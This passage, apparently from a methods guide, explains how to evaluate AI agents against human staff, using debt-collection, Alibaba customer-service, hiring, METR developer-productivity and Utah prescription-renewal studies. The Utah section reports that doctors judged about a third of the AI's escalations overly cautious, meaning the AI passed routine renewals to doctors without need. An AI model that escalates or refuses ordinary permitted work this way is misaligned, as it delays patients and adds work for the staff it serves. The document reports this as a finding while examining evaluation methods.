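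Choi and colleagues estimated the effect of call timing by comparing human callers, to whom the lender assigned borrowers at random. Callers who left less time between calls collected slightly more. This suggests that the AI's longer intervals explain about 1.7 points of the 8.8-point gap on day 2, and its slower follow-up after a promise to pay might explain another 1.4. Human callers also rang borrowers' relatives and colleagues far more often than the AI did, until a new policy in April 2022 stopped both from doing so before day 5. The gap on day 4 was 13.3 points before the change and 9.4 after.

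Calls between 9 and 9.30 in the morning allow a closer comparison, because borrowers answered a quarter of them whether the caller was a human or the AI. Among borrowers who answered, 68 per cent of those called by a human promised to pay, compared with 47 per cent of those called by the AI. By the end of the day, 49 per cent of those who had talked to a human had paid, compared with 31 per cent of those who had talked to the AI.

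Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, and that the AI handles complicated conversations badly. They support the second idea with the length of first answered calls, which over the whole day averaged 28 seconds for the AI and 47 for the humans. But in the morning calls, the AI's conversations were slightly longer than the humans' and it still got far fewer promises, so short conversations are unlikely to be the main reason.

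### A better AI leaves harder cases

The lender upgraded its software five times during the study, and while two versions were in use, it randomly assigned debts to one or the other. By day 5, the version introduced in September 2021 had collected 3.0 points more than the one in use that April. Human callers then took over the remaining debts, and the difference fell to 1.2 points on day 6 and to zero by day 10.

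The human callers collected about 3 points less between day 6 and day 10 because the better software had already collected the easier money. A manager who looked only at their results would wrongly think they had become worse at their job, and their performance pay depended on what they collected. Overall, the lender gained little if anything from the upgrade beyond getting some money a few days sooner. The estimate for day 10 is uncertain by about 2 points either way, so a modest gain is still possible.

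Harder cases can also lead staff to quit. *Better than Human?* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that callers whose share of borrowers with low credit scores was by chance 2 percentage points higher were 3.7 percentage points more likely to quit within three months. A lender that gives the AI the easy cases and its staff the rest should therefore count the cost of replacing those who leave.

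### Other AI collectors

AI callers did much better in another pair of randomised experiments at a loan-collection firm. In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, Fang, Chang and colleagues compared human collectors with an AI that didn't identify itself, and gave instructions about which emotions to display. With suitable instructions (a friendly manner for a minor delay and a stern one for repeated delays), the AI collected 49 to 94 per cent more than the humans. It collected less than they did when the instructions were unsuitable, because it followed them rigidly.

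The AI's score in such a trial partly measures the quality of its instructions. If the firm's managers had known only the unsuitable version, they would have concluded that AI can't collect debts. The two studies also differ in that borrowers at Choi and colleagues' lender could easily tell the caller was a machine, and disclosure can change how people respond.

Companies have begun to use language models for debt collection, but no published randomised trial appears to compare the money they collect with what human callers collect. In *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026) tested whether a Thai voice agent follows the legally required steps, such as confirming that it is speaking to the debtor before mentioning the debt.

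Other researchers have used simulated debtors. In *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025), the models made more generous concessions than the human baseline and took two to three times as long to recover the first quarter of the debt. In *Everyone is unique* (2026), which gives its simulated debtors a variety of personalities, most models succeeded less than 75 per cent of the time. Simulated debtors have no real bills to pay and no future dealings with the lender, so these tests can't show the later effects that a year of real repayments can.

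### Alibaba's workers and their other chats

Choi and colleagues had to infer the effect on human callers from changes in the AI software. The Alibaba experiment of August 2024 measured effects on staff directly by randomly assigning 302 workers to supervise an AI agent built on a language model and 345 to handle every chat themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the agent was switched on. The agent took only standard requests, which made up 5.8 per cent of the total.

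*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* uses a method called difference-in-differences:

Effect = (change among workers with the agent) − (change among workers without it)

Subtracting each group's earlier results removes lasting differences between the workers that the random draw happened to leave.

| Chats | Duration | Customers who came back within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
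| Eligible for the agent | −15% | +2.3 points (not significant) | −0.41 |
| Not eligible | −2% | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.09 |
| All | −3% | +0.3 points (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) |

(The regressions use the logarithm of duration. The paper reads the coefficient of −0.168 for eligible chats as a fall of 16.8 per cent, but e^−0.168 is about 0.85, a fall of 15 per cent.)

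The paper concludes that the agent had limited effects on whether customers came back about the same problem. This is too reassuring for eligible chats, where the confidence interval runs from about 0.6 points fewer returning customers to 5.2 points more. The increase was statistically significant when the researchers analysed the same data by the hour instead of by the day.

If Alibaba had randomly assigned eligible customers to the agent or a person, it would have found only the drop in ratings. Because it randomly assigned workers instead, it also found a small improvement in the ineligible chats, which were 16 times as numerous. Weighted by the number of chats, a gain of 0.09 on 94.2 per cent and a loss of 0.41 on 5.8 per cent give a net gain of about 0.06, in line with the measured total. Overall satisfaction could therefore have stayed level or risen slightly even if it fell in the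 automated chats.

The paper's explanation is that the agent left workers with more attention for their other customers. Workers switched away from each ineligible chat slightly less often and spent about 6 seconds less on other things, compared with an average of 213. These changes are small, and in the hourly analysis the gain in ratings shrinks to 0.06.

**Pay rules** offer another explanation. For ineligible chats, Alibaba paid workers by the number of chats, multiplied by a bonus for quality. For eligible chats, it paid by number alone, whether the agent or the worker replied. Workers with the agent could therefore leave eligible chats to it and concentrate on ineligible ones, where good ratings raised their pay. If a company paid for quality on every chat, the spillover might be smaller and workers might supervise the agent better.

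### When the supervisor steps in

Workers took over from the agent in 65 per cent of its chats. They stepped in when a monitoring algorithm detected an annoyed customer or a request beyond the agent's abilities, and they could also do so on their own initiative. The researchers used the type of problem, the tone of the customer's first message and other details to match each of the agent's chats with one that a worker in the other group had handled from the start.

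| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm detected a technical problem | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm detected annoyance | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

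The paper emphasises the annoyed customers, arguing that they were hard to win back because help came late. Workers also put less effort into these chats, sending an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with about 10 in the other escalated chats. The paper attributes this to workers' sense that the chat was already lost. Pay may also have contributed, since workers earned no quality bonus for rescuing an eligible chat.

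However, the researchers sorted the agent's chats by what happened during them. The "annoyance" row contains only customers who became annoyed, while the matched human-only chats include many who would have stayed calm with anyone, so the row exaggerates the harm. Nobody knows which customers in the human-only group would have become annoyed with the agent, and matching on the first message can't identify them.

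The same problem should raise the ratings in the last row, because the chats that the agent finished alone should be the ones that went best. Customers still rated them 0.86 points lower than similar chats with a person. There were so many of these chats that they account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings for eligible chats, so having a person take over sooner when customers are annoyed would leave most of that fall in place. Only about one customer in six gave a rating, so the fall may not reflect what the others thought.

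### What seventeen days can't show

On 1 September Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers, which ended the comparison. The paper warns that people who only supervise an agent could gradually lose their skills and tire of dealing with frustrated customers, but the 17-day trial was too short to test this. It was also much shorter than the three months over which harder cases led the lender's callers to quit.

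AI can affect staff differently even within one company. *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2025), a field study at a meal-delivery firm, found that AI improved the mood of workers who only answered chats but worsened the mood of those who also covered other channels. A trial limited to chat-only workers would have found only the improvement.

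Alibaba's two groups also served the same platform. The routing system didn't favour faster workers, and the number of simultaneous chats per worker stayed about the same, so it is unlikely that one group received harder work. But if workers with the agent finish sooner, customers may wait less for any worker, including those without the agent. Because both groups would share that benefit, it wouldn't show up in a comparison between them.

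### Customers, workers, sites or time periods

The relief that an agent gives staff in a shared queue can be large. Suppose the broadband company's staff can handle 100 calls an hour and 95 arrive. In the simplest queueing model, which treats the staff as one very fast worker, the average time a caller spends waiting and talking is

1 / (capacity − arrivals) = 1 / (100 − 95) hours = 12 minutes

If a trial randomly sends half the callers to the agent, the staff get 47.5 calls an hour and the average falls to about 1 minute. Having the agent saves the staff's callers 11 minutes, but the trial counts that benefit in the staff's results, which makes the agent look worse by comparison.

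Each choice of randomisation unit captures some effects and misses others.

| Unit | Suited to measuring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Effects on the same people, even a year later | Misses effects on staff and on the shared queue |
| Worker | Effects on a worker's other cases, pay and mood | Both groups still share a queue, and a customer may meet both |
| Site | Effects on staffing and waiting times across a whole office | Usually too few sites |
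| Time period | Effects on a shared queue | Backlogs and repeat callers carry over, and slow effects don't show |

A formula shows how much precision larger units cost. If each worker handles m chats, and the correlation between two chats by the same worker is ρ, the variance of the result is higher than with independent chats by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

At Alibaba, m was about 1,050. If ρ were only 0.01 (an assumed value), the factor would be about 11.5, and the 680,676 chats would carry as much information as 59,000 independent ones, which is still plenty. With six call centres, there are only 20 ways to choose three for the agent. Even if all three beat all the others, that would happen by chance one time in 20.

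A company with a single queue can run a **switchback** experiment, switching the agent on and off for everyone, for example in alternate weeks. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) finds that the usual analysis of switchbacks wastes information, and that a model of the queue can make the estimates much more accurate. With such a model, a trial that randomises individual customers can also show how the whole system would respond to a small change, such as sending slightly more calls to the agent, but it is less informative about the effect of sending all of them.

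Switchbacks suit outcomes that appear immediately, such as waiting times. They wouldn't have worked for the lender's question about outcomes over a year, because a borrower who stayed in debt for months would have heard from the AI in some weeks and from people in others.

Whichever unit a company chooses, it should record how busy the staff were. *Operational Dosage* (2024), a study of trials in services with limited staff, notes that researchers usually don't report how they planned capacity or what level of service people actually received. Without those figures, a reader can't tell whether the agent was compared with rested staff or overloaded staff.

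A company with dozens of teams, each with its own queue, can randomize both teams and customers. It first randomly sets the share of calls that the agent takes in each team, say none, a quarter or a half, and then randomly assigns customers within the team to the agent or a person. Comparing customers within a team shows how the agent performs against staff at that workload. Comparing teams with different shares, using only customers who reached a person, shows how the agent affects the work of its human colleagues.

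## How novelty, disclosure and refusal change the result

A trial only measures how people react to the agent at the time, even with a fair draw and the right randomisation unit. Customers may try it in the first fortnight out of curiosity, or hang up when they learn it is a machine. Workers who have got used to AI may stay out of a trial that could take it away. These reactions can change a result more than any difference in skill between the agent and the staff.

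### Gains that fade

A novelty effect is a change in behaviour that comes from a system's newness and fades with exposure. An effect can also grow with exposure, when people do badly with a system until they learn to use it. Online experimenters call this primacy.

*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's news homepage that replaced a button opening the Outlook.com website with one opening the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28 per cent and clicks on the whole page by 4.7 per cent, which looked like a success, but the extra clicks on the button dwindled day by day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that users pressed it expecting their usual mailbox and stopped once they learned that it opened the app instead. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying people further.

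A poor customer-service agent could look good in a test that counts messages, because customers who can't get an answer send more of them. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* describes a similar case, in which a search engine gives worse results and people search more at first but later abandon it.

Suppose a shop tests an AI sales agent against its staff. In a customer's first week with the agent, purchases are 10 per cent higher than with staff. The lasting gain is only 2 per cent, and the other 8 points halve every week:

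Gain in week w = 2 + 8 × (1/2)^(w − 1)

| Week since first exposure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (%) | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

If all customers start on the same day, a two-week test will measure the average of 10 and 6, which is 8 per cent, or four times the lasting gain. Adding customers would narrow the confidence interval around 8 without moving it closer to 2. If the shop needs a gain of 5 per cent to cover the cost of the agent, it will buy the agent on this result and lose money. Even an eight-week test will give 4 per cent if the shop averages all the weeks. The average for weeks 5 to 8 alone is 2.2 per cent, so the shop should run the test for longer and leave out the early weeks.

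A chart by calendar week can hide the decline. If as many customers first meet the agent in the second week as in the first, the second week's figure averages a 10 per cent gain among new customers and a 6 per cent gain among returning ones, giving 8 per cent. Experimenters therefore also plot results by the time since each person's first exposure. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that this chart can mislead too, because the people who reach a fifth day of exposure are probably the most loyal users. The line may rise or fall only because its later points cover different people.

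### Comparing old users with new ones

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe a way round this problem in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They wanted to know whether people gradually learn to ignore or to notice Google's search adverts. In the simplest form of their method, the experimenter randomly divides people into three groups at the start and switches one group later. The shop could use the same design.

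| Group | Weeks 1 to 4 | Week 5 | Purchases in week 5 (staff = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Staff | Staff | 100 |
| B | Agent | Agent | 102.5 |
| C | Staff | Agent | 110 |

In week 5, groups B and C deal with the same agent at the same time. They differ only in how long they have had it, so

Effect of longer exposure = (B's average in week 5) − (C's average in week 5)

In the shop this is −7.5. Without group C, the shop would see the agent's lead over staff shrink from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent, but it couldn't tell whether customers had tired of the agent or the agent was less useful in week 5, say because of a Christmas rush. Group C's lead over staff that week is still 10 per cent, so a Christmas rush can't explain the drop.

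The method needs many customers at the start, and the shop has to keep some of them waiting. Sadeghi and colleagues propose a simpler check that needs only groups A and B. It subtracts the gap between agent and staff early in the test from the gap late in the test. The result is more precise, but with this check the shop could mistake the effect of the Christmas rush for fading novelty. They recommend using it routinely, then running a longer test if the effect turns out to be changing.

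Long tests can suffer from what *Pitfalls* calls survivorship bias. If the agent drives away dissatisfied customers, those still in group B in week 5 are the ones who like it. For outcomes such as purchases, the shop can avoid this bias by keeping the missing customers in the count with a value of zero, as long as it can still recognise the people who come back.

Evaluators also need to consider who encounters the system repeatedly. Most job applicants meet an AI interviewer once, so its novelty can't wear off for them during a trial, although it can for recruiters who review dozens of its interviews. For a customer who rings about a bill twice a year, how quickly the novelty fades depends more on the number of calls than the number of weeks. Comparing old and new users also can't detect a change in the whole public. Someone who first uses the broadband company's agent in 2028 will probably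 have already talked to many other AI agents.

There is little good evidence on how the effects of current agents change with use. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial with software developers, found no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours with an AI code editor. In a newer, longer trial, Anthropic recruited social scientists in March 2026 who had not yet adopted coding agents, and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two free months of its own agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), after six months this group had started 14 per cent more empirical projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers.

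Those results could mean that papers take longer than six months, or that a new tool leads people to start projects they won't finish, which would be a novelty effect. Only a longer follow-up can distinguish the two. An evaluator who had counted only new projects would have reported a success.

### Telling people that it is an AI

The best-known experiment on disclosure is now mainly of historical interest. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or from human sellers. The chatbot sold as much as proficient sellers did when it didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, but purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent when it disclosed this before the conversation.

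The experiment is still useful for separating two effects:

Y(disclosed AI) − Y(H) = [Y(undisclosed AI) − Y(H)] + [Y(disclosed AI) − Y(undisclosed AI)]

Suppose human sellers and the undisclosed chatbot each sell to 10 customers in 100 (an invented figure). The first bracket, which measures how well the chatbot conducts the call, is then zero. The second, which measures how people react to knowing the seller is a chatbot, is about −8, because the disclosed chatbot sells to about 2.

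Where the law requires disclosure, a company can't deploy an undisclosed agent, so the estimand that matters is the difference between a disclosed AI and a human. A trial that hides the AI estimates only the difference between an undisclosed AI and a human. That is reasonable if the question is whether software can hold a persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues did this when they didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a debater. But a charity that has to tell donors they are dealing with an AI can't assume its AI would raise as much as the one in that experiment.

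Newer results are much less discouraging than those of 2019. In the hiring trial, the AI interviewer identified itself at the start of every call, and the applicants it interviewed still received more offers than those interviewed by people. Jabarian and Henkel found that both groups were about equally likely to recommend the firm to a friend. Applicants found the AI's conversation less natural, but fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3 per cent, compared with 6.0 per cent of those interviewed by people).

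Disclosure may still have lowered the offer rate, because about 5 per cent of applicants in the AI arm refused to talk to an AI. If none of them received an offer, and they would otherwise have received offers as often as the applicants who stayed, the arm's offer rate without the refusals would have been 9.73/0.95, or 10.2 per cent. The refusals would then have lowered the rate by half a percentage point, compared with a measured gain of about one point. This is only a rough estimate of the effect of disclosure, because some people would have refused a synthetic voice whatever it said about itself.

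People's stated reactions to an AI and a human also differed little in *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026). In the study, 3,514 people in Europe read a scripted phone call about an unpaid invoice, with either a human or an AI assistant. On a five-point scale, they rated the human call slightly fairer (4.33 compared with 4.24) and the AI call slightly more efficient (4.37 compared with 4.28), and they trusted the information equally. The largest difference was in stigma, with readers feeling more judged by the human (2.40 compared with 2.09).

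This is weak evidence about how people who owe money would behave. The readers had no debt at stake, and both scripts ended with an agreed payment plan. The human script had longer waits and more pauses, so the scripts differed in more than the label. Two of the three researchers work for a debt-collection firm. Real borrowers at the Chinese lender, who could hear that the caller was software, paid less than those called by people.

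Neither the hiring trial nor the script experiment included an undisclosed AI, so neither gives an up-to-date figure for the second bracket. Job applicants also have more reason to stay on the line than people receiving sales calls, because they may lose a job by hanging up. A company that sells by phone therefore shouldn't expect the 80 per cent drop of 2019, but it can't infer from the hiring trial that disclosure won't reduce its sales.

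The company can test the agent with the exact announcement it plans to use, at the same point in the call, and count everyone who was on the line before the announcement. If the disclosed agent does badly, the company can randomly vary the wording, for example by adding that a member of staff is available on request. An undisclosed arm would measure the second bracket directly, but it would deceive customers and be illegal in some places.

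### People who refuse the AI and people who choose it

The 5 per cent who refused are only some of the applicants who would have preferred a person. When Jabarian and Henkel let one group choose, 78 per cent took the AI and 22 per cent a human. Applicants were assigned to groups at random, so about 22 per cent of the AI arm would presumably have chosen a human too, yet most of that 22 per cent went through with the AI interview. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't mean that nearly everyone is content with the agent. Some applicants who chose the AI may have just wanted the earliest appointment, so the 78 per cent isn't proof that people like AI interviewers better.

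Applicants who chose the AI scored lower on the language and analytical tests. This may be partly because human interviewers turned more people away before the tests. But if weaker applicants do prefer the AI, comparing the outcomes of those who chose it with those who chose a human would be badly misleading.

Suppose 10,000 applicants, half of them strong and half weak, can choose between the AI and a human, and the AI raises everyone's chance of an offer by one percentage point.

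| Applicants | Chose the AI | Offers | Chose a human | Offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3,400 | 510 (15%) | 1,600 | 224 (14%) |
| Weak | 4,400 | 220 (5%) | 600 | 24 (4%) |
| All | 7,800 | 730 (9.4%) | 2,200 | 248 (11.3%) |

The AI does better with both strong and weak applicants, but its overall offer rate is almost 2 points lower because more of the weak applicants chose it. Adjusting for test scores would help only to the extent that the scores measure the differences between applicants who chose the AI and those who didn't, and they wouldn't measure confidence or a bad phone line.

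The choice group is still useful if the firm compares it as a whole with the group that had to take the AI. The 78 per cent who prefer the AI get it in both groups, so they cancel out, and any gap must come from the other 22 per cent:

Effect of a human on those who prefer one = (offer rate in choice group − offer rate in AI group) / 0.22

In the example, the choice group as a whole gets 978 offers, or 9.78 per cent. If all 10,000 applicants had to take the AI interview, they would get 1,000 offers, or 10 per cent. Dividing the difference of −0.22 points by 0.22, the share who chose a human interviewer, gives −1 point. This matches the example, where a human interviewer lowers these applicants' chances by one point. The formula assumes that having a choice doesn't itself change how people perform. Dividing by 0.22 also makes any random error about four and a half times as large, so the firm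 needs big groups.

An applicant's choice also tells the firm something. In the example, 73 per cent of those who chose a human are strong, compared with 44 per cent of those who chose the AI. Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, of Florida State University, study the consequences in *Choice as Signal*, with a model based on data from the hiring trial. Applicants in the model pick the interviewer who they expect will make them look stronger. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises the three cases they consider:

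- If the firm ignores the choice, applicants gain and the firm loses. It makes more hires, including more bad matches.
- If the firm uses the choice as evidence and applicants don't know this, the firm hires more accurately. High-ability applicants gain and low-ability applicants lose.
- If both sides know that the choice counts, the firm and high-ability applicants gain slightly, and low-ability applicants are still worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

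In simulations, Jabarian and Reshidi found the best overall results when the firm combined human and AI screening.

The model gives evaluators a reason not to rely on the pattern of choices in a trial. Once applicants learn that asking for a human makes them look capable, more weak applicants will do so, and a correction based on the old pattern will be wrong. A firm that wants to know whether the agent suits some people better than others can ask all applicants which interviewer they prefer, then assign one at random. It can then compare the AI with human interviewers separately among those who preferred the AI and those who preferred a human.

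### Workers who won't go without AI

People can also avoid the arm without AI. Two METR experiments show how quickly this became a problem among software developers. Both compare tasks where developers may use AI with tasks where they may not, so they belong under "combine".

For the first, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers in early 2025 and paid them $150 an hour. The developers worked on software projects that they knew well, with an average of five years' experience on each. They listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin flip then decided for each task whether they could use AI. The measure was

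S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39). The raw difference was 34 per cent, but the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder, and Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to correct for this. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the Cursor editor, which are far weaker than current agents, so the slowdown is poor evidence about AI now.

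The gap between what people believed and what was measured is of more lasting interest, because a company that asked its developers whether AI had made them faster would have got the wrong answer. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

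Sixteen developers are a small basis for a general claim. An outside reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumes that AI's effects vary between settings as much as treatment effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, a repeat of the experiment, even with the same AI, could find that using it changes the time taken by anything from a 55 per cent decrease to a 193 per cent increase.

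METR began a second experiment in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers now declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

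| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thinks both probably understate the true speed-up and that AI was helping developers more by early 2026, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much more.

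Withholding tasks from the experiment can greatly distort the result. For example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours without AI. AI saves 5 per cent of the time on six of them and 60 per cent on the other four, an average of 27 per cent. If the developer withholds three of those four, the average saving on the remaining seven tasks is 13 per cent. If the developer withholds all four, it is 5 per cent. The random assignment is still valid in each case, but the experiment measures the effect of AI only on the tasks that the developer was willing to do by hand.

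Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were assigned to work without AI, and one completed none of their tasks in that arm. This is a separate problem because it makes the two arms differ after assignment. If people abandon the longest tasks, the average time without AI comes out too short, and AI again seems less helpful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

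METR's belief that the missing tasks would have shown larger gains relies on the developers' sense of where AI helps, which was wrong on average in the first experiment. TFD (2026) reanalysed the second experiment in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6 per cent speed-up across the whole sample. The estimate was 12 per cent for tasks that developers had expected to finish at least an hour sooner with AI, and 5 per cent for the rest. This suggests that developers had some idea of which tasks AI would speed up, although TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a large difference.

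TFD also makes a rough correction for the missing data. It assumes that half the developers and half the tasks are missing, and that these would have resembled the ones with the highest gains in the sample. The corrected estimate is a speed-up of about 20 per cent. But the developers who stayed away may have gained far more than anyone who took part, and no analysis of the participants can show whether they did.

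### Replacing the arm without AI

An evaluator can make the unaided arm easier to accept. METR considers shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. Another option is to change the odds, so that a task has an 80 per cent chance of allowing AI instead of 50. If p is the share of tasks with AI, the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to

1 / [p × (1 − p)]

This is 4 at even odds and 6.25 at 80 per cent, so the experiment needs about 56 per cent more tasks at 80 per cent for the same precision. The extra tasks may be worthwhile if the higher odds persuade developers to submit tasks they would otherwise withhold. Either way, the evaluator should ask participants to list every task before they decide which to submit, to record how many tasks are missing and of what type.

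Randomly assigning developers instead of tasks would stop them from picking tasks, but METR expects it would deter even more of the people who rely on AI. Anthropic recruited researchers who hadn't adopted a coding agent, so it didn't have to ask anyone to give one up. Its results therefore describe slow adopters, and that group is shrinking. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20 per cent in March 2026 to 40 per cent in October.

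METR's newest design drops the group that works without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, all participants tried to make the same script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Researchers randomly assigned each participant to a newer model, Claude Fable 5, or an older one, Claude Opus 4.6, and allowed eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

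Nobody in this design has to work without AI, and nobody can withhold a task. But it covers only one task and compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure how much either adds to a person working alone. An evaluator could try to estimate a new model's gain over unaided work by multiplying its gain over an old model by the old model's gain over unaided work. The old model's gain would have to come from an earlier trial, and the estimate is right only if that gain would be the same for the new task and the new participants. METR's figures for early and late 2025 show that this assumption is unsafe.

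Surveys are easier to run than experiments, but they depend on the same beliefs that were wrong in the first experiment. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more value they produced were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. Company data have problems too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a summary of METR's study of Anthropic, gives estimates of how much the company's progress has accelerated that range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis.

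If the broadband company's staff don't yet use AI, it can test them unaided now and keep the recordings, case files and times for later comparisons. If it waits until everyone has worked with AI for a year, the only people willing to work without AI may be those it helps least.

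## Clinical studies: agreement, restricted doctors and usual care

Studies of medical AI nearly always compare it with humans in some way, but the strength of the comparison varies widely. Utah's regulators count how often doctors agree with an AI that renews prescriptions. Microsoft gave its diagnostic system and a group of doctors the same cases, but did not let the doctors use their usual resources. A Swedish trial randomly assigned women to breast screening with AI or to usual care, meaning the screening they would have had anyway.

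### Agreement with a reviewing doctor

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, describes the procedure. A patient proves their identity online and photographs the old prescription label. The system looks for a more recent prescription, asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness, and then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle requests for controlled substances.

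The agreement required doctors to check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would check every decision after the fact, and from then on they would check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The state has since tightened the early stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to the next stage, and the state must approve the move.

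These checks can catch common faults but not rare ones. If doctors find no dangerous renewals among 250, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate is still about 1.2 per cent, by the rule of three. The later random sampling of 5 per cent of renewals is weaker still. If 10 renewals in 10,000 were dangerous, it would miss all ten about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the other 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, who called 31 per cent of these escalations overly cautious.

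| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 19 | 9 |

Overall, the doctor and the AI agreed on 85 requests in 100. Most requests for a refill are unremarkable, though, so even a program that approved everything would have agreed with the doctors on about 75 (the 66 and the 9). A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds what two parties would reach by chance, given how often each says yes:

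kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is about 61 per cent, so kappa is about 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI was clearly doing more than approving every request, but 0.61 is much less impressive than 91 per cent.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a higher figure of 97 per cent, which counts a recommended renewal as approved if either of two doctors approved it. The second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first hadn't approved, so the second review could only raise the score. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor approved 91 and the second approved six of the other nine. If the second doctor is as strict as the first and would also approve 91 overall, that doctor would have turned down six that the first approved,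 and only 85 would have had both doctors' approval.

By the same arithmetic, however, the two doctors would agree with each other on only 88 renewals in 100 (85 approvals and 3 refusals), so a 91 per cent agreement rate with the AI is about as high as anyone could expect. Slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, presented to the medical board, likewise report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

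### Why agreement can't show who is right

Suppose somebody knew the correct decision on every request. Where the only options are to renew or not, exactly one side is right whenever the doctor and the AI disagree, so

AI's accuracy = doctor's accuracy + share of cases where only the AI is right − share where only the doctor is right

If the doctor is right on 90 of 100 requests and the AI disagrees with the doctor on nine, the AI could be right on anywhere from 81 to 99. The agreement rate is 91 per cent at either extreme, because it counts every disagreement against the AI, even when the AI is right and the doctor is wrong. It also counts shared mistakes as successes, so an AI that always agreed with the doctor would score 100 per cent but be only as accurate as the doctor.

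Shared mistakes are a particular risk in Utah because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new heart medicine, the doctor reading its notes may not learn of it. The reviewers in the first five months also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent evaluation. A better check would have a doctor question some of the patients directly and decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. Other experts could then judge the disagreements without knowing which decision was the AI's.

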